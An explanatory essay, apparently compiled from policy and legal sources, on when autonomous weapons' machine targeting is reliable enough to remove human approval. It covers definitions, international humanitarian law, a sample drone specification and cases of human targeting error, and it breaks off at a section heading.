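# Autonomous weapons and human decision-making: when is machine targeting reliable enough to remove the human?

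## What it means to take the human out of the loop

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The US Navy has used one, the Phalanx, since 1980. This radar-guided gun finds and shoots down missiles flying at a ship, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. Newer weapons use cameras and image-recognition software to look for vehicles on land, in places where civilians live and drive. Governments have discussed rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons at the latest meeting, in November 2026, and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

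People who argue about these weapons often ask whether a human is "in the loop". The phrase is imprecise because an attack is a series of tasks, which armed forces call the targeting cycle. An army can give some of these tasks to a machine and leave the rest to people.

### The targeting cycle, with one drone and one vehicle

A loitering drone is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle over an area for some time before diving on a target. Suppose a brigade wants to use one against an enemy armoured vehicle.

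Much of target selection happens before the drone takes off. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes this stage in NATO doctrine. The alliance's governing council approves the sets of targets that planners may consider, and commanders designate things that nobody may strike. For a target such as a bridge, staff then compile intelligence on it, test the sources, consult lawyers and put it on a ranked list for the commander's approval, perhaps weeks before an attack. For a vehicle that appeared that morning, staff use a shortened version of the same process, whose main steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

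A person can find the vehicle by watching the drone's video, or software can scan the picture and mark anything shaped like a vehicle. Fixing it means establishing where and what it is. An operator does this by eye, using knowledge of the two armies' equipment. Software compares the image with a target profile, a stored description of the features that count as a match, and accepts the match if its certainty reaches a set level. Tracking means following the same object even when it drives behind a barn or joins a column of other vehicles. Manufacturers have already automated some of this. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target that an operator had selected even after the data link failed, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

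The next step is approval, which the doctrine confusingly calls "target". When people run the attack, an authorized officer weighs the likely harm to civilians, checks the rules of engagement and approves or rejects the strike. In an autonomous attack, nobody does this for the particular vehicle. As Sari describes it, a positive match with the profile serves as both validation and approval. Then the drone dives, and either a pilot or its own seeker steers it to the end. Afterwards, a person or a program assesses from the video whether the strike worked or a second drone is needed.

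Some of these steps matter more than others. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out that a machine tracking a target that a person has already identified raises far fewer worries than a machine that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person. Counting the automated steps therefore reveals little about whether a person is still in the loop, since a drone could fly, search, track and dive by itself while an officer still approves the strike.

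### The Pentagon's categories and the loop

The US Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who chooses the target. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but it still counts as autonomous because it needs nobody's approval to fire.

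The brigade's drone can fit any of these descriptions. If it sends back a picture and waits for the operator to approve the attack, it is semi-autonomous, and the human is in the loop. If it attacks what it finds unless an operator watching the feed calls it off, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the human is on the loop. If it flies beyond radio range and attacks whatever fits the profile, it is autonomous, and the human is out of the loop because nobody can intervene after activation.

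The two sets of terms do not match exactly. An operator who selects a formation of ten tanks has selected a specific target group, so a weapon that then attacks the ten in turn is semi-autonomous, even though nobody approves each hit. A human on the loop can supervise a drone only while the radio link works, so jamming can leave the drone unsupervised in mid-flight unless its designers made it break off when the link fails.

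According to Just Security, "any armored vehicle" is probably too broad to be a target group, but the limit is unclear. The directive's glossary is clearer, counting a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group but not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. A drone ordered to find any tank of one model in a valley is therefore an autonomous weapon, however carefully the commander chose the valley. Another of Just Security's examples is harder to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The definitions do not settle whether the drones may now hunt those tanks one by one as members of the group the commander selected.

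Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its settings and the operator's orders as well as its engineering, so inspecting the aircraft alone cannot settle the question. Anduril, an American manufacturer, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the aircraft can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions when used this way. UN investigators reported that the Turkish Kargu-2 was used against retreating forces in Libya in 2020 without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

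These definitions may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the 2023 wording in November.

### The argument over "select"

These definitions depend on what "select" means. The commander with the valley chose a class of target, an area and perhaps a period of some hours, and the drone's software then chose particular vehicles within those limits. Sari observes that if selecting covers both acts, even an autonomous weapon does not select entirely by itself, because people did part of the work. If it covers only the last act, the machine does all the selecting, but only because the definition leaves out what the commander contributed.

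Diplomats in Geneva have changed their wording on this several times. In 2019 their expert group agreed to refer to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target. By May 2025 the draft text covered weapons that can "select and engage"; "identify" returned in December, and the draft of June 2026 covers a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its human operator. The choice between "or" and "and" determines how many weapons the rules would cover. With "or", new rules might cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. With "and", a state could keep a weapon outside the rules by having someone rubber-stamp one of the three steps.

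"Identify" is no easier to define. Sari finds at least five uses of the word in the talks, each describing something that would happen at a different time. It can mean that a sensor detects an object against the background, that software matches the object with the profile, or that the weapon confirms it has found the specific vehicle its operator sent it after. Some delegates use it to mean writing the profile, long before launch, and others to mean the legal judgment that the vehicle is a military objective.

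Sari would read "select" broadly to include identifying targets, and then ask which tasks people completed before activation and which they left to the machine. The June 2026 draft is already close to this approach. Under the draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human set the class of targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group.

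Lundgren and Wood reach a similar position from philosophy. They propose a minimal definition, to which a lawyer or an engineer adds what the purpose requires, such as how much autonomy the weapon has, in which steps of the cycle, and whether it is used against people or equipment. They reject more demanding definitions, such as the one the British defence ministry used until recently, which required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". That wording made it easy for the government to declare that it had no such weapons. The criticism seems right, because a definition that leaves out nearly every weapon in service doesn't help anyone who has to judge those weapons.

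### Weapons that already fit the definition

By the broad definition, armed forces took the human out of some attacks long ago. The Phalanx gun searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Britain argued in 2018 that such a gun detects targets using parameters set by its controller and does not select them by reasoning. But the Pentagon's definition does not require reasoning, and the Pentagon counts supervised defences of this type as autonomous weapons, because it lists them among those exempt from a special senior review.

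Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, are more contested. Lundgren and Wood count them as autonomous under the standard definition, along with missile interceptors and even landmines. Sari looks at how a crew uses the missile. When a crew fires the American HARM at a radar it has already identified, the crew has selected the target, and the missile's seeker only improves the aim. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, can take off without anyone knowing where a radar is. It circles over an assigned area, compares each emission it picks up with a library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent before impact, it aborts the attack.

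Sari's distinction fits the directive better. The Pentagon classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous when crews fire it so that, as far as they can arrange, only the targets they selected are in the seeker's view. If the crew widens that view to a whole search area, the same kind of missile starts to behave like a Harpy. The directive does not apply to landmines, and Sari denies that a mine selects anything, since it merely reacts to whoever sets it off.

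Weapons such as the Phalanx and the Harpy have been in service for decades, so the question now is which tasks to hand over to machines, and where, rather than whether to permit any autonomy. The Phalanx fires at objects that are military by nature, in places where there are mostly no civilians. The Harpy identifies hostile radars by their emissions, the feature that defines that class of target.

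An armoured vehicle provides no such signal. Its outline is only a proxy for the facts that make it a lawful target, and software trained on examples to recognise such features is only as reliable as that proxy. Sari uses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition with learned image recognition, as the model for this kind of weapon. In standard use, a person assigns each munition a target before release. According to the manufacturer, the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the munition may attack something else if it cannot find that target. The customer can therefore change how much of the targeting decision is left to the machine without buying a different weapon.

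### Target-recognition software and frontier AI models

The software inside such weapons differs from the AI that most people now use. The Harpy's signature library and the SPICE-250's image recogniser only check whether a signal or picture matches a profile. A frontier AI model, such as Claude or GPT, is a general-purpose system that can summarise reports, write code and plan a series of actions. Its more obvious military use is in a headquarters. Scale AI, an American company, describes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would use incoming data to propose courses of action to commanders and to plan, test and execute multi-step tasks. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

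Sari distinguishes software that only advises from weapons, because at least one human decision stands between its output and the use of force. He also notes that a weapon in the field has far less computing power than a headquarters, which is one reason he expects it to take over only the last few steps of the cycle. CSIS would instead treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from detection to strike, as a weapon system. That proposal has some merit, because if an officer approves every target a program proposes, the human decision on which Sari relies may provide little check on the software.

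Image recognisers and general-purpose models need separate evidence of reliability. A test of how often an image recogniser mistakes a lorry for a tank doesn't measure how often a general-purpose model misreads an intelligence report, and a general-purpose model's good results on office work don't show how well a weapon's seeker performs in smoke. Public argument easily confuses the two kinds of software, as in the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

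In the valley case, the human is out of the loop because no person looks at the particular vehicle and approves the attack on it. Whether an army should allow this depends on two questions. The first is how reliable the machine must be, at this task and in this place, before commanders can remove that person. The second is whether reliability is the right test at all, since it might be wrong to leave the killing to a machine even if it made fewer mistakes than any officer.

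## Define the task, the place and the legal standard

Whether a weapon is reliable enough depends on what it has to get right. For attacks in war, most of those requirements are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel and India have not signed. Its core rules are also customary law, so they bind those states too. The ethicist Nathan Wood (2026) notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that nearly a third of the rules in the Red Cross's study of customary law involve the duty to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

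### What the law demands of an attack

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives and at fighters who are not out of combat. Article 48 states the basic rule. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time.

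Recognising a tank's shape settles only part of this for the drone searching a valley for tanks. A burnt-out tank may still match the profile, but destroying it gains nothing. A farm lorry full of shells is a lawful target because of its use, which its outline doesn't show. A drone that attacks only tanks can ignore the lorry, but it has to detect that the burnt-out tank is a wreck.

Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Somebody has to apply this rule to the drone by setting a minimum match score, and the protocol doesn't specify how high that score should be.

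Article 41 protects people who are out of combat: prisoners, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of combat. A machine would therefore have to perceive whether people are combatants and also what they are doing, such as whether a soldier has dropped a rifle or is crawling towards it.

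The proportionality rule bans an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. To apply this rule without a human, a machine would have to find the civilians near the tank, including those indoors, and estimate how many the warhead would hurt. It would then have to weigh that harm against how much destroying the tank would help the operation. Cameras can help it count the civilians, but weighing the harm requires knowing the commander's plans.

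Article 57 adds precautions in attack, which require people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but the article does not specify who must stop it. In an ordinary strike, it is obvious who that is, but an autonomous drone may have nobody watching it. Either the drone must then keep checking and break off the attack itself, or the commander must make sure in advance that no further checks will be needed.

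None of these articles gives a permitted error rate. They use words such as "feasible", "excessive" and "in case of doubt", and courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. An honest mistake is therefore not automatically a violation, but no error rate by itself makes a mistake acceptable. Using a drone that mistakes one tractor in a hundred for a tank might be reasonable in an empty desert but reckless beside a farmers' market.

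### The objection that machines cannot tell who is who

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) argued that machines lack three things that distinction requires. Their sensors could show that something was a human being but not much else. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to turn into code, since the protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. And machines lacked the common sense to interpret a battlefield. Sharkey's example was the Harpy, which cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

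Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is reducing the harm from an attack by choosing and aiming the munition well, and the US military already had software for this. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. If software cuts the expected deaths at a school from 200 children to 50, somebody still has to judge whether anything could justify killing 50.

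Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) focused on intentions. In one example, two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. The soldier could recognize a game and a worried parent, but a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. In another, a robot sentry has shot an intruder once and cannot determine whether the person is badly wounded, pretending to be, or only knocked down, so it might shoot again unnecessarily.

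Some of this is now out of date. Sharkey thought limited visual discrimination might be possible in narrow circumstances within fifty years. Three years later the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who is himself worried about these weapons, accepted in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that existing systems could tell a tank from civilian cars and trucks. Recognising a type of object has turned out to be much easier than understanding what people are doing.

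Critics now put more weight on context. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, stresses that fighters often wear no uniform, so an attacker has to judge them by their behaviour. It also cites software that armies already use to help find targets, some of which locates people by their mobile phones. Phone-mast data gives no precise position and cannot show who is holding the phone. The group finds it implausible that autonomous weapons could ever do what the law requires. The phone example is good evidence about present tools, but it can't support a forecast about all future weapons, and Sharkey's fifty-year forecast is a reason to be wary of such predictions.

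Another version of the objection concerns foresight. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the duties to verify targets and limit harm depend on attackers being able to foresee how their weapons will perform. If attackers can't foresee this, the attack is unlawful even if by luck nobody gets hurt. The briefing covers software that advises on targets, not autonomous weapons, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a weapon that acts on its own output.

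### Reliable at what, where, and in whose hands

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users intend, in a stated task, environment and period. Critics often leave out the task, environment and period, which is Wood's main complaint in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024). Wood asks the reader to imagine giving a rifle a single score between 0 and 1 for how seldom it jams. The score would be high in a laboratory, lower in a temperate forest, lower again in a swamp and perhaps lowest in a sandy desert. It would also depend on the user, because a trained marine, unlike a novice, clears sand from the breech. So Wood thinks the useful question is whether a weapon is reliable for a given task when a given user uses it.

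This seems right, but measurement is still necessary. An army that accepts the argument needs a separate figure for each set of conditions in which it means to use the weapon, which takes much more testing than a single score. Removing the human also changes when the user's skill matters. Nobody can wipe mud off the lens of a drone that is beyond radio range, as the marine can clean the rifle between shots, so the crew has to use its skill before launch to choose the place, the moment and the settings.

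Wood's second example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally locks onto the strongest radio source in front of it and cannot distinguish a military emitter from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are present, it may well destroy a civilian radar. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour. The missile has worked as designed, and the fault lies with whoever fired it there.

Sharkey's example of a radar on a school roof is nearly the same case. Sharkey concludes from it that the machine cannot comply with the principle of distinction. Wood would say that the machine doesn't have to, because distinguishing is the commander's job, and a commander who has established that every radar in the area is military has already done it. On this view, the weapon's inability to distinguish matters only where it could hit something protected. Wood reads the protocol better on this point,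 because it places its duties on the people who fight.

But the missile is an unusually favourable example, because anyone can state its rule in a sentence and work out where the rule will fail. Predictability, meaning how well a given user can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, is much lower for an image recogniser trained on thousands of pictures. Its users may not know that it misidentifies a certain trailer under a tarpaulin as a tank until it attacks one. Wood replies that opaque systems can still be reliable, as combat dogs are, and that less predictable weapons have fewer permissible uses. Human Rights Watch answers that tests give only a partial picture of opaque software, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. Both sides accept that commanders need to foresee what a weapon will do, but they disagree about how much testing can help them do so.

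In the third example, an army sends autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench, with software that confines them to the trench and to a short period. Wood thinks this is arguably permissible without direct human oversight. An artillery crew may lawfully shell a purely military position without making a new judgment before each shell, so the drones should not need one before each shot.

The comparison with shelling resolves the concern about civilians, since there are none in the trench, but it is less adequate for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In the later article, Wood explains that the law requires different things of infantry clearing a trench and of aircrew attacking it from above. Soldiers on the ground can hear screams and look at a person before firing, so they must spare enemies whom a pilot could not have recognised as out of combat. Wood adds that what an autonomous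 weapon can recognise depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting. A drone flying along a trench with a camera is a few metres from the people in it, so its position is much closer to the infantryman's than to the gunner's. The trench example works for a drone that dives once and explodes, but less well for one that moves from person to person.

### Whether the law judges the weapon or the attack

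Wood's 2026 article goes further and argues that the principle of distinction governs attacks, and governs weapons only indirectly. Its main example is an enemy command centre in a city, next to an office block. Five to ten civilians work in the centre as cleaners and secretaries. In the example, the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has a guided bomb that would kill everyone inside, and an autonomous drone with a gun that would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians. The drone would kill those civilians because its software mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

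Wood concludes that the law permits the drone and would normally require it, because the attacker must choose the means that does the least harm to civilians. A critic would object that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone aims at them. Wood answers that a machine does not attack anybody in the legal sense. It executes a process that a person started, and that person attacked the command centre. If an inability to distinguish civilians from combatants made the drone unlawful, that would apply even more to the bomb.

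This is a strong argument against the claim that a weapon must be able to tell civilians from combatants before anyone may use it. It also shows that an error rate means little unless we know where the weapon will be used. A drone that kills perhaps half the civilians in a building would be indefensible on a shopping street, but here it is the more humane of the two options. That result holds only if these two weapons are the only choices. Article 57 requires attackers to consider all feasible means, and if the radio link works, these include the same drone with a soldier who checks the picture and can recognize a mop.

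The command centre is also a known building, so the commander can identify it as a specific objective. When the drone searches a valley for tanks that nobody has located, the commander cannot do this and relies on a general belief that whatever matches the profile in that valley that afternoon will be a lawful target. This makes it harder to argue that the person launching the drone has already distinguished lawful targets from unlawful ones.

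Wars against fighters without uniforms test this belief hardest. Wood accepts that neither people nor machines can tell such fighters from civilians when nobody is fighting, and proposes that a machine should treat everyone as a civilian until it detects them using a weapon against friendly forces or protected people. This rule is cautious, because it would spare lookouts and people who phone in mortar strikes, whom the law may allow an army to attack. But it fails in a case that Human Rights Watch described in 2012, in which a child points a toy gun at a soldier. The child meets the condition for attack unless the software can tell that the gun is a toy, and the drone in Wood's own example can't tell a gun from a mop.

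### When civilians arrive after launch

Wood's reply depends entirely on what the commander knows at launch, and that knowledge becomes less reliable over time. *Losing Humanity* describes a hypothetical aircraft that has correctly identified an enemy leader in a city when a school bus drives into the scene. An attack that may have been proportionate a minute earlier may no longer be.

The longer an attack lasts, the more likely it is that a civilian vehicle will arrive during it. Suppose civilian vehicles cross a stretch of the valley at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives during an attack lasting *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/2), which is about 12 percent for fifteen minutes, 39 percent for one hour and 86 percent for four hours. These are the chances that a civilian vehicle arrives, and the drone might well not attack it. But knowing that the road was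 clear at launch helps a commander judge the risk of a fifteen-minute attack and is almost no help with a four-hour one.

Shells and bombs cannot turn back either, and the law has never banned them for that reason. Their flight is short enough that the estimate made at launch usually still holds on impact. Wood acknowledges that an autonomous weapon without limits of time and area could endanger whole regions. The comparison with shells and bombs therefore holds for a brief attack in a small, well-observed place. A longer attack needs another way to meet the duty to cancel, either a person with a working link to the weapon or software that recognises civilians and breaks off the attack.

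An attacker should not be able to argue that nothing "became apparent" because nobody was looking, since that would reward armies for giving up the ability to look. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a party that chooses a method too fast to allow checks cannot then plead lack of time. The same reasoning should apply to an army that had a drone it could recall but sent one it couldn't.

### When fighters try to surrender

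Surrender is harder for a machine to handle than civilian traffic because the target's own status changes. A tank crew that was a lawful target becomes protected when it surrenders, even if it is still in the same tank. Sparrow gives two reasons why machines will struggle to recognise this change. Seeing that soldiers have left cover, dropped their weapons and raised their hands takes much better perception than seeing that they are soldiers. The signals also vary between countries and kinds of unit, so a machine has to recognise the intention to surrender. Some soldiers may pretend to surrender in order to attack. The protocol prohibits this as perfidy, but a drone that spares anyone with raised hands would encourage it.

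Wood replies that the law does not require anyone to guess at hidden intentions, because Article 41 protects a person who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender. The burden is on that person to use a recognised signal, such as a white flag or raised hands, and software can learn to recognise those. Manufacturers of some South Korean sentry guns have reportedly claimed for years that their guns can do this. Wood's argument answers much of the worry about hidden intentions, but it doesn't show that a drone will spot a white cloth through smoke, and a claim about a fixed gun watching a border is weak evidence about a moving weapon.

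Sparrow considers several ways to stop autonomous weapons from attacking soldiers who have surrendered. Requiring a human's permission before each attack would solve the problem, but the weapon would no longer be autonomous and would be useless when the enemy jammed its radio. Attacking only units that are firing would also help, since those have plainly not surrendered, but the enemy would learn to stop shooting whenever a drone came near. Soldiers could carry electronic surrender beacons, but militias probably wouldn't have them, and a soldier who lost one could not surrender at all. Sparrow prefers to limit autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is rare or easy to see. Submarines surrender by surfacing and flying a white flag. Tank crews typically turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and climb out onto the vehicle or stand beside it, and Sparrow thinks a machine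 could plausibly learn to recognise this.

Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how well an autonomous weapon must perform: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He leaves the choice open, but anyone who thinks a surrendered soldier has a personal right not to be attacked is unlikely to be satisfied with the first.

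The delay between launch and strike also matters. Sparrow describes a weapon as on a "tight leash" when a person picks a few targets under observation and the weapon arrives soon afterwards. That person can check for surrender before launch. A torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if the ship surrenders in that time, sinking it is a tragedy but not a war crime. A weapon on a "long leash" searches for targets over a wide area for hours or months, and nobody checks whether the crew it finds has surrendered. Sparrow remains undecided about such weapons. If the chance of hitting people who have surrendered is low enough, a commander can perhaps accept responsibility for that risk. But Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and using a weapon to which nobody can surrender comes uncomfortably close to that.

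Wood's view that the human attacks at the moment of launch makes this case worse. Sparrow observes that if launching the weapon is the attack, it is most natural to count it as an attack on everything the weapon might strike. The more units fit the profile, the more likely it is that one has already surrendered. Wood does accept that autonomous weapons need at least some way to recognise people who are out of combat, unless an army uses them only for single strikes that cannot kill people already wounded by the first blow.

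Both replies therefore hold for short attacks on equipment in places that people have recently observed. They weaken as the attack gets longer, and they are weakest for weapons that target individual people.

### A specification for one drone

*A Hazard to Human Rights* lists limits on target types, area and duration among the elements of meaningful human control, and Wood relies on the same limits to make a weapon predictable. An army could write these limits down before any testing. The specification below is for the loitering drone in the valley, and its figures are illustrative.

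| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Target class | Tanks of one named enemy model, with a warm engine, that match the profile on both the camera and the heat sensor. No other vehicles and no people on foot. One drone makes one strike. |
| Area | A box two kilometres by three on the valley floor, with a margin of 500 metres around every house. |
| Duration | Fifteen minutes, starting no more than thirty minutes after a crew last observed the whole area. |
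| Conditions and users | Daylight, without smoke, fog or snow. A crew trained on this drone. |
| Expected civilian presence | Nobody on foot, and on average one civilian vehicle every two hours. If observation shows more, the crew does not launch. |
| Conditions for aborting | A person or an unidentified vehicle within 100 metres of the target; open hatches with people on or beside the tank, a turret turned to the rear, or a white flag; a match on only one sensor; loss of position; the end of the fifteen minutes; or a recall order, if the link works. The drone then flies to an empty point and disarms itself. |

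Requiring a warm engine excludes most wrecks. Limiting the drone to a single model of tank excludes troop carriers, because some armies use the same hulls as ambulances. The rules on surrender will make the drone pass up some lawful targets, since crews often drive with the hatches open and infantry ride on tanks. An enemy who learns the rules will do both on purpose. The commander has to decide whether the drone is still worth sending. If the army later wants it to fly for an hour, or to hunt lorries as well, the test results for this specification will not cover the new task.

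## Choose the human performance to compare against

Suppose the army tests the drone against this specification and finds that 2 in every 100 attacks hit something other than a tank. The law sets no permitted error rate, so people on both sides of the debate usually compare this rate with that of humans. The result depends on which humans they choose, and good data on any of them is scarce.

### Four possible standards

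Under the least demanding standard, the drone must do no worse than the average soldier. If an army may lawfully send soldiers who make mistakes at a certain rate, a machine with the same or a lower rate adds no risk to civilians in any one attack. It may still add risk overall, because a drone that needs no pilot is cheaper to send and the army may attack more often. With the same error rate, an army that attacks three times as often will hit three times as many wrong vehicles.

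Comparing the drone with the best-trained crew protects civilians better, but it can be unrealistic if the army has only a few such crews and needs them elsewhere. The army can also compare the drone with a human and a machine working together, where the software marks a vehicle and an operator looks at the picture before approving the strike. Two checks should catch more mistakes than one, as long as the operator really examines the picture.

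The strictest standard is near-perfection, which Sparrow considered for recognising surrender. No army achieves it with people or existing weapons, so requiring it in avoiding every kind of mistake would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons.

The choice of comparison can change the result. In a hypothetical case, average crews hit the wrong target in 4% of attacks, the best crews in 1%, and crews with software in 0.5%. The drone, at 2%, does better than the average crews but worse than the other two groups.

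Article 57 requires commanders to choose the least harmful feasible means, so the most defensible baseline is whatever the commander could otherwise have done. If the radio link works, an operator could approve the strike, so the drone without its operator has to match the two together. If the enemy is jamming the link, the alternatives may be artillery, a crewed aircraft or no attack. Calling off the attack endangers no civilians in the valley, though the tanks may later kill soldiers. A drone could therefore be reliable enough to replace artillery during jamming but not to replace its own operator once the link is restored.

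### What is known about human error

The best public data come from American operations. CNA (2018), a US organisation that analyses military operations, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, where troops mistook civilians for fighters and attacked them. The other main cause was collateral damage, where troops attacked a real target and also hit civilians they had not seen.

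One of CNA's examples is from Kunar province in 2011. Soldiers at an observation post had come under attack every day for a week. They saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. None had the headscarves that women there usually wear, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their scarves to carry the grass in them. The attack killed one girl and wounded four other young people.

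People also make such mistakes when they are not rushed. In Uruzgan province in 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for three and a half hours. Image analysts at another site told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack, never heard this. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties.

CNA also reports that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, even though drones had good cameras and small warheads. It blames a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and overconfidence in the aircraft, which led units to adopt inadequate procedures. The figure applies only to that war and period, but people decided to fire in both kinds of strike, so the difference must come largely from the missions and the organisation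 around them. An error rate for "humans" is therefore an error rate for a particular military unit with particular procedures, much as Wood argued that a weapon and its user have to be judged together.

Procedures can also change quickly. After an incident in 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, the international force in Afghanistan moved some decisions to an earlier stage. It studied normal civilian activity in an area before an operation, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need bombs and artillery less. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year, and CNA found no apparent harm to the missions or to the troops' own safety. These are before-and-after comparisons in a changing war, and CNA was assessing measures that its own analysts had helped to design. Still, the improvement supports CNA's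 main recommendation that diplomats should worry less about who pulls the trigger and more about how many mistaken attacks the whole targeting process produces.

Better procedures also change the human baseline. A drone that outperforms the soldiers of 2008 may not outperform the same soldiers after two years of such improvements. The earlier safeguards are still necessary when a machine takes over the last decision, because knowing what normal traffic looks like in the valley helps a commander decide where to send the machine.

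### Three mistaken attacks

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread data from Aegis, the ship's radar and computer system, and concluded that a fighter was descending to attack them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that investigators blamed the sailors and not the computers.

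The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, cites an explanation based on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The captain suspected that the aircraft was hostile and discounted the possibility that it was civilian. Heller also cites the case as an example of people trusting a computer too little. Both explanations may be right. Either way, the failure was in how the people and the machine worked together, since the machine had the correct altitude and the people did not use it.

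In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, describes a long series of failures. The fighter pilots twice reported that they could not identify the helicopters electronically. The crew of a radar plane knew that the Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell them. Each pilot then made a single pass, at a speed and distance that made him unlikely to see the markings. Officials told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots' hurry. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman could not identify them but did not tell him so, which meant that the second human in the loop added little protection.

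In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model as the one it struck. Heller recounts that the Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, because the operators had discounted signs that did not fit, such as people moving around the compound unexpectedly. But *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) notes that the Inspector General also found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, quotes an official finding that the surveillance feed "obscured" the identification of civilians, and its researchers have seen the same problem in other declassified cases.

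Software might not have shared the operators' expectation of an attack, but it would have had the same poor picture. Lewis and Ilachinski used the Kabul strike to ask whether AI could have helped people instead of replacing them. They suggest software that alerts operators, who tend to fixate on the target, when anyone enters the target area, and they conclude that such tools might have averted the harm. If they are right, a crew with these tools would be a harder standard for an autonomous weapon to beat than the crew that fired in Kabul.

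These cases are famous because they went so badly wrong. They show how trained people make mistakes, but they can't show how often.

### The soldier in the comparison

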